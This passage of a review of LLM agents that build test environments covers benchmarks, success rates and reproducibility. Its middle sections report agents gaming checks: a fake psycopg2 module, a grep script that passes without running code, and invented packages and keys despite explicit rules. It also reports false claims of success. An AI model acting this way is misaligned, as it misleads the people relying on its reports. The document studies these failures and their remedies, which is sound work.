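Failed image builds are the most common type of failure. Stronger models wrote better test scripts but failed at the build almost as often as weaker ones. Models that reason at length before answering had fewer script failures but more build failures. Fu and colleagues conclude that language models do not reason systematically about dependencies.

About five in six of the faulty submissions contain a script that passes on the unfixed code, while few have missing dependencies. This is because SWE-Builder runs the script only with the reference patch applied. A missing package usually makes that run fail, so the agent notices and repairs it, but a script that can't detect the bug still passes, so the agent submits it.

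One way to write such a script is to do the right steps in the wrong order:

```bash
git apply test.patch
git checkout HEAD -- tests/test_tidebook.py
service postgresql start
pytest tests/test_tidebook.py
```

The first line adds `test_below_datum` to the test file. The second deletes that test by restoring the file from the old commit, perhaps because the agent wanted to start from a clean copy. The three old tests then pass with or without the fix.

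In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, repeatedly made this mistake. After they trained it on records of successful environment construction, errors in applying the test changes fell by 79% and errors in writing Dockerfiles fell by 47%. The trained model reached 39.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval, up from 19.5% and slightly above the best of the ten models that Fu and colleagues tested. It submitted 58.3% of its attempts, so nearly a third of its submissions failed.

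Automatic construction often fails even when dependencies are simple. For 67 of the 334 tasks, a few standard commands, such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`, are enough to produce an environment ready for testing. SWE-Builder succeeded on only 39.1% of these easy tasks, compared with 28.4% of the others. For RepoLaunch, the rates were 21.7% and 5.3%. Since installation is simple for the easy tasks, many of their failures probably come from the test script.

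### Why Go is easier than C++

Go had the highest success rate on Multi-Docker-Eval, averaging 54.5% across the ten models. JavaScript and Ruby averaged 41%, Python 37%, PHP and C about 27%, Rust 16%, and C++ and Java 11%.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of this to how standardised each language's tools are. A Go project normally lists its dependencies and their versions in `go.mod`. The `go` program downloads them, compiles the code and runs the tests, and most projects need few system libraries. An agent can therefore set up many Go repositories with the same commands. Python projects vary more, but a large share of them use pip and `pytest`.

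C++ has no standard build tool. One project may use CMake and another plain Make, and either may need a particular compiler and system libraries that the agent must install separately. Java has standard build tools, Maven and Gradle, but Fu and colleagues note that its builds often depend on specific versions that are hard to infer from the repository.

PHP has a different weakness. The models submitted 46.0% of PHP tasks as finished, but only 27.6% worked. According to Fu and colleagues, the agents often took a completed installation as proof that the environment was ready, even when the tests couldn't run. They attribute this partly to the variety of PHP test frameworks, which makes the right test command harder to find.

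Standard tools can't fully explain the differences in success rates between languages. JavaScript projects also use many test frameworks, yet JavaScript had one of the highest success rates. Rust has a single standard program, Cargo, for dependencies, compilation and tests, but its success rate was far below Go's.

The choice of projects probably matters too. Multi-Docker-Eval has only four or five repositories for most languages, so one difficult project can pull down a language's average. On MEnvBench, which has 20 repositories per language, Rust reached 43% and PHP 40%, both ahead of Java. Go was easy and C++ was hard on both benchmarks, so the evidence for those two results is stronger.

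### Results with newer models

The language models in these studies date from 2025. In October 2026, Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, published results on Multi-Docker-Eval with newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their own system, SpecBuild, plans several different ways to set up a project, for example with different base images, and tries them in parallel. It returns the first environment that one of its agents declares finished. With GPT-5.5, the results were:

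| System | Submitted as finished | Met the fail-to-pass condition | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 62.3% | 23.4% | 46 | $4.27 |
| SWE-Builder | 60.8% | 32.3% | 65 | $1.44 |
| MEnvAgent | 62.0% | 46.4% | 27 | $0.98 |
| SpecBuild | 74.9% | 58.4% | 21 | $3.12 |

RepoLaunch, SWE-Builder and MEnvAgent submitted almost the same share of tasks, but MEnvAgent's environments worked twice as often as RepoLaunch's. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore a poor basis for comparing systems, even when they use the same model.

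The model still makes a large difference. SpecBuild's success rate was 30.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 38.0% with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Switching SpecBuild from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.5 raised the success rate by more than 27 percentage points, whereas switching from MEnvAgent to SpecBuild, both with GPT-5.5, raised it by 12. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models at the end of 2026, so current rates may be higher.

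Shi and colleagues also tested whether agents fail only because they run out of attempts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an agent that followed one route at a time succeeded on 22.2% of tasks. With about three and a half times the budget, it succeeded on 25.1%, and five independent agents in parallel succeeded on 24.8%. Planning different routes in advance raised the success rate to 29.9%. This suggests that some failures come from an early choice, such as the base image or package manager, that later repairs do not fix.

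However, running attempts in parallel does not help when an agent wrongly reports success. SpecBuild stops the other attempts as soon as one agent reports success, including any that might have worked a few minutes later.

C++, Java and Rust remained the hardest languages for all the systems. Time per task also varied widely by language. RepoLaunch averaged 13 minutes per Go task and succeeded on 40% of them, but it averaged 83 minutes per C task and succeeded on 10%.

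### Two benchmarks called EnvBench

General coding agents can also write Dockerfiles. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) compares a specialised system of the same name with two general agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The test set has 54 repositories, 21 that accompany scientific research and 33 from Multi-SWE-bench. EnvAgent built an average of 43.5 executable environments, against 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code.

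Cheng and colleagues' test set, EnvBench, is unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name by Eliseeva and colleagues, which checks for missing imports and compilation errors.

In the newer EnvBench, "executable" means the Docker image builds and the container runs without a critical error. A container with the `tidebook` code but no `psycopg2` could meet this standard, since nothing has to import it. The figure of 43.5 out of 54 is therefore not a fail-to-pass rate.

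A separate score covers more of what a project needs. Cheng and colleagues wrote 2,108 checks by hand, about 39 per repository. Some look for a file, a program or an environment variable, and others run a build or test command. Their composite score combines these checks with the share of executable environments:

composite score = share of environments that are executable × average score on the checks in those environments

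Containers that ran were often incomplete. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent built 49 executable environments (90.7%) and had a composite score of 74.0%, which implies an average score of about 82% on the checks in those environments (74.0 / 90.7). Claude Code with the same model built 25 executable environments and scored about 65% on the checks in them.

The headline figures are weaker evidence about Codex and Claude Code than they appear. All the systems received the same prompt, which asked for a Dockerfile but did not tell the agent to build it or repair errors. EnvAgent builds the image and revises the file as part of its fixed procedure. On average, it took 12 to 43 minutes per repository, depending on the model, while Codex and Claude Code took 23 to 84 seconds. They can hardly have built and tested many of these images in that time.

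The models were also old by late 2026: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose inexpensive models because a strong model can make up for a weak agent design. The result is good evidence that building and revising helps these models, but it does not show how well a current version of Claude Code would do if asked to test its own Dockerfile.

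### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be ranked together

MEnvAgent's 38.4% on MEnvBench is not directly comparable with EnvAgent's 81% (43.5 out of 54), because success on MEnvBench requires tests that detect a bug, while EnvAgent's result only requires a container that runs. The projects, models and time limits also differ.

Results from a single system show how much the benchmark matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, ran their build agent on four benchmarks with GPT-5.4, making three attempts at every repository:

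| Benchmark | What counts as success | At least one of three attempts succeeds | Each attempt counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent's | The numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests match the expected ones | 80.0% | 64.0% to 70.0% |
| SetupBench | The benchmark's own check command reports success | 90.7% | 68.5% to 75.9% |
| Installamatic's | At least one test passes | 92.5% | 75.0% to 90.0% |
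| Repo2Run's | `pytest` can run or collect the tests | 94.0% | 75.2% to 86.0% |

The benchmark that compares test counts gives the lowest success rate, and the one that accepts test collection as success gives the highest. The benchmarks also differ in the languages they cover, with 14 in ExecutionAgent's and only Python in Repo2Run's. *EnvPilot* notes that ExecutionAgent's benchmark is not tied to fixed commits, so its projects can change between studies.

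The number of attempts matters almost as much. On SetupBench, 68.5% of repositories succeeded in the first round, and 90.7% succeeded at least once in three rounds. The higher figure applies to benchmark builders, who can use the fail-to-pass check to pick out a working environment automatically. A developer who wants to run an unfamiliar project once can expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

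A system and its evaluator can apply even a simple criterion differently. The system in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* failed on 38 of 200 Python repositories, although an environment only had to pass test collection. In 17 of these failures, the image was built but collection failed. Most of the 17 had passed the system's own check, which collected tests from each project's designated test folders, while the evaluator searched the whole repository.

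Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between papers. SWE-Builder reached 37.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval with DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025, but only 32.3% with the much newer GPT-5.5 in 2026. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this work. Shi and colleagues stopped every task after 90 minutes, and SWE-Builder took 65 minutes on average, so the limit may have cut off many of its attempts. Some packages may also have changed in the meantime. The rankings within each paper are still informative, but the 2025 score is not a fair baseline for the systems tested in 2026.

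## When a build agent passes the check without a working environment

A passing test is good evidence of a working environment if it runs against the real software. Whether it does is less certain when the agent being checked also chose the commands, wrote the test script and could edit any file in the container. The agent can then make the tests pass either by building the environment or by changing what the tests run against.

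Suppose a build agent can't get PostgreSQL to work for `tidebook`. Instead of installing `psycopg2`, it puts a file of that name in Python's package folder:

```python
# psycopg2.py, written by the build agent
rows = []

class Connection:
    def cursor(self): return self
    def execute(self, sql, values=None):
        if values: rows.append(values)
    def fetchone(self): return rows[-1]
    def commit(self): pass

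def connect(name): return Connection()
```

This substitute keeps the readings in a list in memory. `test_save` stores a reading, gets the same reading back and passes. The fail-to-pass condition holds too, because `test_below_datum` never uses the database. A benchmark would accept the environment and then grade some patches wrongly. A patch that misspells a table name passes, since the substitute ignores the SQL. A correct patch that calls `executemany` crashes, because only the real package has that method.

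Chen and colleagues met a related problem while building SWE-Universe. Their build agent writes its own test script, which has to meet the fail-to-pass condition. Some scripts met it by searching the source files for text that the reference patch adds. For `tidebook`, one line would be enough:

```bash
grep -qF -- '-?' tidebook/parsing.py
```

The command searches for the optional minus sign in the maintainer's pattern. It returns the right exit code on both versions, even in a container without Python, but it would reject an agent that fixed the bug by rewriting the function.

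To catch such scripts, Chen and colleagues use a language model as a detector that reads each script and rejects those that never run the project's code. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scripts that gave the right exit codes for 85.6% of the pull requests, but scripts that also passed the detector for only 75.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 77.8%. The drop for each model doesn't include any such scripts that the detector missed.

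### Packages that the agent could not obtain

In an ordinary project, a fake package and a real one can give the same test results, which makes fabrication hard to count. Matter, in a project report at Uppsala University, avoided this by making a correct setup impossible. Each of four small test repositories needs an invented package that the agent has no legitimate way to get. The first is on a private server that requires a login, the second is on a server inside a company network, the third is available only through a vendor's own channel, and the fourth is on a server whose certificate the container does not trust.

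The tests need the missing package, so they can pass only if the agent writes a replacement or changes the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) earlier applied the same logic to coding agents by giving them tests that contradict the task description.

The instructions in Matter's first runs did not forbid replacement packages. In almost every run, the agent tried to install the real package, failed, and wrote a local substitute. This happened with GPT-4o in Repo2Run, with Qwen3.5-Plus in SetupX, and with DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

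Matter then tested whether adding a rule to the prompt would help, using SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus. The rule prohibited writing, imitating or copying in a missing dependency and defined the correct outcome as reporting that the environment could not be configured. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of the 24 runs with it. Of the other nine runs, five ended in the required refusal and four reached the step limit.

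Putting the rule in `CONTRIBUTING.md`, the repository's guide for developers, helped even less. With the rule there, 21 of 24 runs fabricated the package, and many agents never opened the file. When Matter showed the agents the file at the first step, 9 of 12 fabricated the package with the rule in the file, and all 12 did with the rule in the prompt instead. That last result is much worse than the earlier 15 of 24 with the rule in the prompt, which is a reason not to rely much on any single figure.

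The agents' written reasoning shows that some had noticed the rule. One mentioned it twice, failed to reach the package server, and created the package anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report a failure, and decided that it was merely "providing the missing dependency". These notes may not explain why the agents acted as they did.

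A benchmark needs the real package, whatever the agent's reasons for using a stand-in. Calling this cheating may still be unfair to the agents in the first 16 runs, because no rule forbids it and their task was to get the tests to run. Developers also often replace an outside service with a stand-in during testing.

The artificial repositories also don't show how common fabrication is in practice. Matter removed a component from each of three real projects, lark, kedro and supervision, and SetupX recovered all three components from public sources. In a fourth project, nonebot2, Matter added a test that needed an unavailable secret key. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, created a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected result to match. This suggests that agents fabricate mainly when honest methods fail, but four projects are too few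 to estimate how often agents would fabricate across a large collection.

### A way to stop and report

A build agent that is only rewarded for passing tests has no good option when the tests cannot pass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting a fault in the task. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests. They hardcoded answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of runs with no intervention, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with a written policy against cheating, and 5.3% with both.

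Matter tried these measures on build agents. Repo2Run and SetupX have many parts that could affect the result, so Matter wrote a simpler system, MinimalSetupAgent, which has only a shell and a command for finishing with an explanation. After each run, a grader ran the tests on the final state in a fresh container without network access. Each model had 16 runs in each condition, divided between two of the impossible repositories. Matter had made these repositories more realistic after an agent remarked that one looked like a test. The table gives the number of runs in which the tests passed, which means the agent had fabricated something.

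| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 16 | 16 |
| Report tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and report tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| The same policy and report tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and report tool; a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

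The report tool did not help on its own because neither model ever called it. A direct rule naming the forbidden behaviour greatly reduced fabrication, especially when combined with the tool. The rule alone stopped most of Qwen's fabrication, but the 13 honest runs all continued until they reached the 60-step limit. With both the rule and the tool, 15 of Qwen's 16 runs ended with a report and one reached the limit.

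The last condition did better than the direct rule alone, none against three, but the difference could easily be chance. Matter also added the report tool and the automatic stop together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Carrying the successful combination over to the existing systems took further changes. The next table covers 16 runs per row, all with Qwen3.5-Plus:

| System | How the agent could report | Tests passed | Agent reported |
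|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | Not at all (original system) | 15 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | As a text command | 16 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | As a native tool call | 13 | 4 |
| Repo2Run | As a native tool call, with a new prompt | 0 | 16 |
| SetupX | Not at all (original system) | 15 | 0 |
| SetupX | As a text command | 7 | 9 |
| SetupX | As a native tool call | 0 | 16 |

With a text command, the model writes its action in an ordinary reply and the system extracts it. With a native tool call, the model uses the structured format that its interface provides for actions. Switching every action to native tool calls was enough to stop the fabrication in SetupX. Repo2Run's original prompt stresses passing the tests, and the system repeats that demand after every step. Repo2Run's agent stopped fabricating only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. One of these changes might have been enough,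 but Matter did not test them separately.

Letting agents report a setup as impossible could also make them give up on projects they could have built. Matter included a buildable control repository, which the agents configured in every graded run and never reported as impossible. That is reassuring, but the control came with a documented preparation script. A harder project, with an obscure but available dependency, would be a better test.

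When a build agent honestly reports that it cannot build a repository, a large benchmark loses only one of very many candidate tasks. Leaving out such repositories may also bias the benchmark towards projects with simple, public dependencies. That seems a smaller problem than keeping environments with fake packages, since the bias is at least visible in the list of rejected projects.

The build agent's goal can also depend less on passing tests. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* tells its build agent to expect failing tests and never try to make them pass. The agent is done once the test command runs and writes a report containing at least one test, so it has no reason to edit an expected value or pin a package just to make a test pass. But it isn't done if a missing module stops the tests from running, so it still has a reason to fake a package it can't obtain.

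### Stopping too early without faking anything

An agent can also wrongly report success because it checked too little. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 51 tasks based on published research software. The agent receives a paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and must set up the machine to run a chosen experiment from the paper. A verifier hidden from the agent then runs a small version of that experiment. It searches the log for crashes and missing packages, then looks for the specific output the experiment should produce.

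Five language models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own. The others ran out of time or steps.

In one example, GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with little computation. It installed the method's library, tested it on a toy model and declared success. The hidden verifier ran the repository's training script with 64 examples and three training steps, and the script stopped because the package `huggingface_hub` was missing. The agent's test was genuine, but it used only one part of the software, and a different part needed the missing package.

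In its final notes, the agent reported success in 60 of the 102 runs but only partial success in 32. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, accurately reported partial success after failing to adapt a 2011 storage system to modern libraries. Only one of the 33 runs reported as partial successes passed the verifier, so these reports were also informative.

In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent tried a real script, program or command from the project before stopping. Wang, Qian and colleagues conclude that agents test the wrong target or a weaker one than the task requires. This may be partly because the agents were instructed to run "a simple smoke test", such as a small demo, and not to run the full experiments. A toy model fits that description fairly well. An agent that knew which part of the paper mattered might have chosen a better test.

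The two failures need different remedies, even though in both cases the agent reports a working environment that does not exist. A rule against fake packages would not have prevented the AdaLoRA failure, and a convincing fake would still have gone undetected if the agent had tested more thoroughly before stopping.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measures false reports directly. The agent states which abilities the environment has, such as running computations on a GPU, and hidden checks test each claim. Agents that left uncertain entries blank made fewer false claims than agents that marked them as working. A blank entry shows the builder which ability to check, though it does not improve the environment itself.

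### Checks by other agents

In Zhou and colleagues' SetupX, a separate verifier agent judges the setup agent's work. The setup agent can call the verifier during setup, and the verifier then runs the tests in the same container and decides whether any failures come from the setup or from the project. The verifier may not install packages, change settings or edit project files, so it can't repair the environment it is judging. The setup agent is told to finish only after a successful verification.

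Read-only access doesn't undo what the setup agent did earlier. If `psycopg2` is a fake module, the verifier's tests import the fake module.

When the setup is finished, two more agents audit the result. The Prosecutor looks for faults and has instructions to distrust the earlier reports. It has to:

1. identify the project's language and build tools;
2. read the record of the setup;
3. import the main dependencies, using the same Python as the setup agent;
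4. try a selection of the commands in the README;
5. run the tests;
6. write down specific charges, with evidence for each.

The Judge then runs one or two commands of its own for each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence is wrong, the problem concerns an optional dependency, or the cause lies outside the environment. A single confirmed charge fails the setup.

This procedure covers more than a build agent's own report, and each charge must pass a fresh check, which protects against false accusations. But the Judge does not look for further problems, so any that the Prosecutor misses go through.

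In most of its steps, the Prosecutor also looks for something that breaks, but a good substitute package imports without an error and passes the tests. The setup record would show that the agent wrote the package, but the Prosecutor would have to recognise this as a fault, and Zhou and colleagues' definition of a valid environment doesn't cover where a package came from.

Matter reports that SetupX accepted fabricated setups as successful. It gives no separate count for SetupX and does not specify whether the verifier, the Prosecutor or the Judge let them through. The finding is therefore a warning about the system as a whole and does not measure the reliability of the final audit.

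Zhou and colleagues used qwen3.5-plus for both the setup and the audit. SWE-Universe likewise runs its detector on the same model as its build agent. Separate instructions and a separate conversation keep the checker from simply continuing the build agent's reasoning, but both may miss the same problems.

Research on other tasks supports this concern. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models that answer questions about medical images judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for each model's general leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards wrong solutions from the same family of models.

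An examiner of an environment can run commands and see what happens, an advantage over one that judges answers about images, so the size of the bias may be quite different here. All eight systems in Zhou and colleagues' comparison used the same model, so a shared bias would probably inflate every success rate and affect the ranking less. SetupX may still have an edge, because its own verifier checks for many of the faults that the Prosecutor checks for later.

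Using another company's model as the examiner is a sensible precaution, but different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Matter's first runs, models from four developers all wrote substitute packages. An examiner from any of these developers might also accept a substitute as ordinary setup work, unless it is told to check where each package came from.

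### Hidden tests and clean rebuilds

A build agent can't tailor its work to a test it never sees. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Hiding all the tests would hurt a build agent more, because it uses failing tests to find out what is missing. A grader can instead let the agent use the existing tests and keep others hidden. For `tidebook`, a hidden test that sends a faulty SQL command and expects an error would expose the fake `psycopg2`.

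Wang, Qian and colleagues set up every DeployBench task by hand and wrote a verifier for each, and they say this work is why the benchmark has only 51 tasks. Anyone building a benchmark with tens of thousands of environments would need to generate the hidden tests automatically and then check those tests too.

Some protections take less work because they only limit what the agent's changes can affect. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, rebuilds each program from its source code instead of using a compiled file that the agent left behind. It runs the program under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. It also changes the inputs of some public tests so that memorised answers fail. For build agents, restoring the project's original test files before grading would have undone the edited test in nonebot2, but it would not have removed a fake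 package stored elsewhere in the container.

Rebuilding the image from the recorded commands, as *BeyondSWE* does, also removes some fakes. If the agent in the `tidebook` example had created `psycopg2.py` in an editor whose edits weren't recorded in the command history, the rebuilt image would lack the file and the tests would fail. But if the history includes the command that wrote the file, the rebuilt image will contain the same fake package.

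The build script at least makes the fake easier to find. A line that creates `psycopg2.py` looks different from one that installs `psycopg2` from the public package index, and a program could flag every dependency that did not come from a known source. Some flagged dependencies would be legitimate, such as a library the project's developers keep in their own repository, so a person or another model would have to review them. Matter leaves automatic detection of replacements in a finished environment to future work.

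## Keeping a verified environment reproducible

Builders check an environment once, but people may use the benchmark for years. A build is repeatable if the same script always produces the same environment, and a run is repeatable if the same environment always gives the same test results. If a new package release breaks `tidebook`, a rebuilt environment fails the tests, while containers from the old image still pass. If the database server sometimes starts too slowly, `test_save` fails occasionally even in the old image.

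### An unchanged script, a different environment

Flask, a Python framework for websites, relies on a package called Werkzeug. Flask 2.2.2, from August 2022, set a minimum version for Werkzeug but no maximum. A build script with the line `pip install flask==2.2.2` therefore gives different results depending on the date:

| Date of the build | Werkzeug version that pip installs | `import flask` |
|---|---|---|
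| September 2022 | 2.2.2 | Works |
| Early October 2023 | 3.0.0 | Fails: cannot import name `url_quote` |

Werkzeug 3 had removed `url_quote`, a function that the older Flask imports. The script names an exact version of Flask but never mentions Werkzeug. The change in Werkzeug is an example of dependency drift, in which the packages or services that a build relies on change over time.

The cause can be hard to guess. *Heads up about breaking change in library used by Flask*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes a site that stopped loading after a deployment. The developer had only added lines to `robots.txt`, but the deployment had also reinstalled the packages. Adding `Werkzeug==2.3.7` to the requirements fixed the site. In a question that appears on the package site DepScope, another developer saw the same error only when running `pytest` and suspected the `pytest` version.

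Some projects could not use an older Werkzeug. Arch Linux's *[python-quart] was updated to a version which requires flask 3.0.0* (2023), a bug report from that October, lists a version of the web framework Quart that already required Werkzeug 3.0 or later.

For *Dockerfile Flakiness* (2024), Shabani, Alian and colleagues took 8,132 projects whose Dockerfiles built successfully and rebuilt them about once a week from April to December 2023. With no change to the Dockerfile, 798 (9.8%) failed at least once because of something outside the project, such as a missing base image or an incompatible package. The share of projects with any failed build was probably higher, because the count leaves out failures of Docker's servers and faults in the projects' code.

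A build that still succeeds may install different package versions. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still worked. The researchers could compare installed packages with the original image for 1,096 images, and only 70 had exactly the same versions. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages differed. Most changes were small updates, and the researchers did not run the projects' tests, so the study does not show how many test results would have changed.

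### Pins and date limits

The usual protection is a pin, which names one exact version. For `tidebook`, the pinned requirements could be:

```text
psycopg2==2.9.3
pytest==7.1.1
```

As in the Flask example, these lines don't pin every version, because `pytest` depends on about half a dozen other packages that they don't list. `pip freeze` prints every installed package with its version, and a builder can pin that whole list.

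The base image needs to be pinned too. `python:3.10-slim` is a tag, which its publisher can move to a newer image at any time. A digest is a hash computed from the image, so `python:3.10-slim@sha256:<full hash>` always refers to the same image.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives an example of a Dockerfile with a pinned digest, a fixed timestamp and the line `pip install flask==3.0.0`. Two builds produced bit-for-bit identical images. But the study ran both builds on the same platform to detect random differences, not drift. The Dockerfile doesn't pin Flask's dependencies, such as Werkzeug, so a build a year later could still differ.

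A benchmark also doesn't need bit-for-bit identical images. Only 30 of the 1,123 Dockerfiles that Solarin could build gave identical images without special settings. All the remaining differences that Solarin analysed included timestamps or other file metadata, and many included log files. These rarely matter to a project's tests.

Pinning only part of an environment can cause builds to fail. One project studied by Shabani and colleagues used an old, fixed base image for the programming language Go but let its dependencies change. The build failed when a dependency needed a newer version of Go. Another project used `alpine:latest`, which always refers to the newest release of a small Linux system. Its build failed when a new release stopped pip from installing packages outside a virtual environment.

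Malka and colleagues found that good Dockerfile practices, including pins, were weak predictors of which images would rebuild. Their statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation. A complete set of pins may still help, because their rules checked individual commands in a Dockerfile, and a file can pin every package it names without pinning those packages' dependencies.

SetUpAgent uses a date limit instead. It installs Python packages with uv, an alternative to pip, and Vergopoulos and colleagues show a command of this form:

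```bash
uv pip install -r requirements.txt --exclude-newer 2022-04-11
```

The limit also covers indirect dependencies. In the Flask example, a limit in September 2022 would rule out Werkzeug 3 even if nobody knew it caused problems. The method is convenient for old commits, where nobody has a list of working versions to pin. But it selects from the versions available on that date, and the original developer may have been using older ones.

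A builder can pin the system packages that this limit doesn't cover, but Linux archives often keep only the current version of a package, so the pinned command fails once a newer version replaces the pinned one. Debian also offers dated snapshots of its archive, which work much like a date limit.

The following table compares the protections. The column for pins assumes a complete list of Python packages.

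| What changes | Pinned Python packages | Date limit for Python packages | Stored image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Python package version appears | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The Linux archive updates a system package | Build may change | Build may change | No effect |
| The package index deletes an old release | Build fails | Build changes or fails | No effect |
| A file that the build script downloads moves or changes | Build may change or fail | Build may change or fail | No effect |
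| A website that a test contacts closes | Test fails | Test fails | Test fails |

A stored image gives the best protection because nobody has to reinstall anything, but it works only as long as someone keeps the image. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that developers had uploaded in 2023 and could no longer obtain 2,079 of them. Images are also hard to modify, so benchmark maintainers should keep the build script as well, in case an image disappears or needs repair.

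### How SWE-bench came to use stored images

SWE-bench originally relied on conda, a tool that creates separate Python environments on the user's machine. SWE-bench added explicit package versions in April 2024, according to its change log. Results still varied between machines because conda did not remove differences in operating systems and user settings.

SWE-bench moved to Docker on 27 June 2024. Its *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes the earlier conda setup as "underspecified". In the new harness, the reference patches, which are the repositories' own fixes, consistently resolved 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks (99.78%) and all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

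The new harness made runs more consistent, but each user still had to build the images, which could differ depending on when they were built. The research organisation Epoch AI cites the script for one Django task, which requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2` and `argon2-cffi >= 16.1.0` with no upper limit on either version. The base image also downloads the conda installer from an outside website, and the build for some versions of the plotting library matplotlib upgrades all the system packages.

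Some software versions in these images aren't specified in any script. Conda chooses a version of pip to suit the Python version, so a Django task from 2015 with Python 3.5 received pip 10. The setting `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1`, which stops pip from storing downloads, works in current versions but crashes those before pip 19. An engineer at Epoch AI lost a day to this problem.

Epoch AI built the images once and put them in a public registry. The builds succeeded for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This figure counts images that built, unlike the similar figure of 2,289 from June 2024, which counts reference patches that passed. At the time of the announcement, every image had only the tag `latest`, so a user who wants to repeat an evaluation exactly should also record the digests.

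SWE-bench now provides ready-made images, which its harness downloads by default. The documentation for a later version, *swebench 5.0.2*, includes a command that checks whether the images still exist in the registry.

### Repairs to SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

Stored images did not end the maintenance. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models and lists the repairs that the company made to public benchmarks before testing them. These are the repairs for SWE-bench Verified:

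| Task | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| astropy-8872 | The installed version of setuptools, 68.0.0, prints a warning that makes the grader report a failure | Pin version 58.0.0 |
| astropy-7606 | `pytest` prints a test name ending in `[unit0]`, but the task expects `[]` | Match the two names |
| sphinx-8475 | The tests contact a w3.org address that now refuses access | Accept the refusal |
| django-10097 | Tests fail with the reference patch because of a problem in closing the SQLite database | Ignore this exact error if it is the only failure |
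| Eight tasks from requests | The tests use httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load | Run a local substitute, with the public site as a fallback |

Pinning a dependency preserves the chosen version, whether or not it is the right one. The astropy-8872 image pinned setuptools to an exact version, but it was the wrong one, so every new container had the same fault.

SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in other languages, had also drifted. For a task from the Rust library tokio, Poolside pinned `rand` to 0.8.5, `rand_core` to 0.6.4 and `getrandom` to 0.2.15.

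Terminal-Bench (2025) tests agents on command-line work, such as compiling an old program or recovering a password. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks with stored images. But agents can use the internet while they work, and some tasks download packages or data during the run. Poolside repaired drift in nine tasks, including `build-pmars`, `crack-7z-hash` and `rstan-to-pystan`.

The benchmark's maintainers reported a similar result in May 2026, only six months after the release of version 2.0. Version 2.1 corrected 28 tasks, including nine whose outside dependencies had changed (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

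Poolside also ran into rate limits. A package server may allow a few downloads from one address but refuse hundreds at once, so a task that works alone can fail when an evaluation runs many tasks in parallel. Poolside copied the outside dependencies of seven Terminal-Bench tasks into its own storage and supplied the uv installer with every image. Local copies solve both drift and rate limits. Poolside also added automatic retries for unreliable services, which help only with temporary errors.

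Some repairs make a test less strict. If a repaired test accepts a refused connection as a correct result, it can no longer detect a patch that breaks the handling of the address it connects to. This may be better than a test that fails every patch, but two companies that repair a benchmark differently are no longer running quite the same benchmark.

### Flaky tests and repeated checks

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code. Common causes are threads that finish in an unpredictable order, random numbers, and waits that are sometimes too short. The usual check is to run the tests several times and reject a task if any result changes.

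If a test fails independently with probability p on each run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A test that fails 10% of the time therefore passes five runs in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The table gives other cases.

| The test fails in | Survives 3 runs | Survives 5 runs | Survives 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| 10% of runs | 73% | 59% | 12% |
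| 30% of runs | 34% | 17% | 0.1% |

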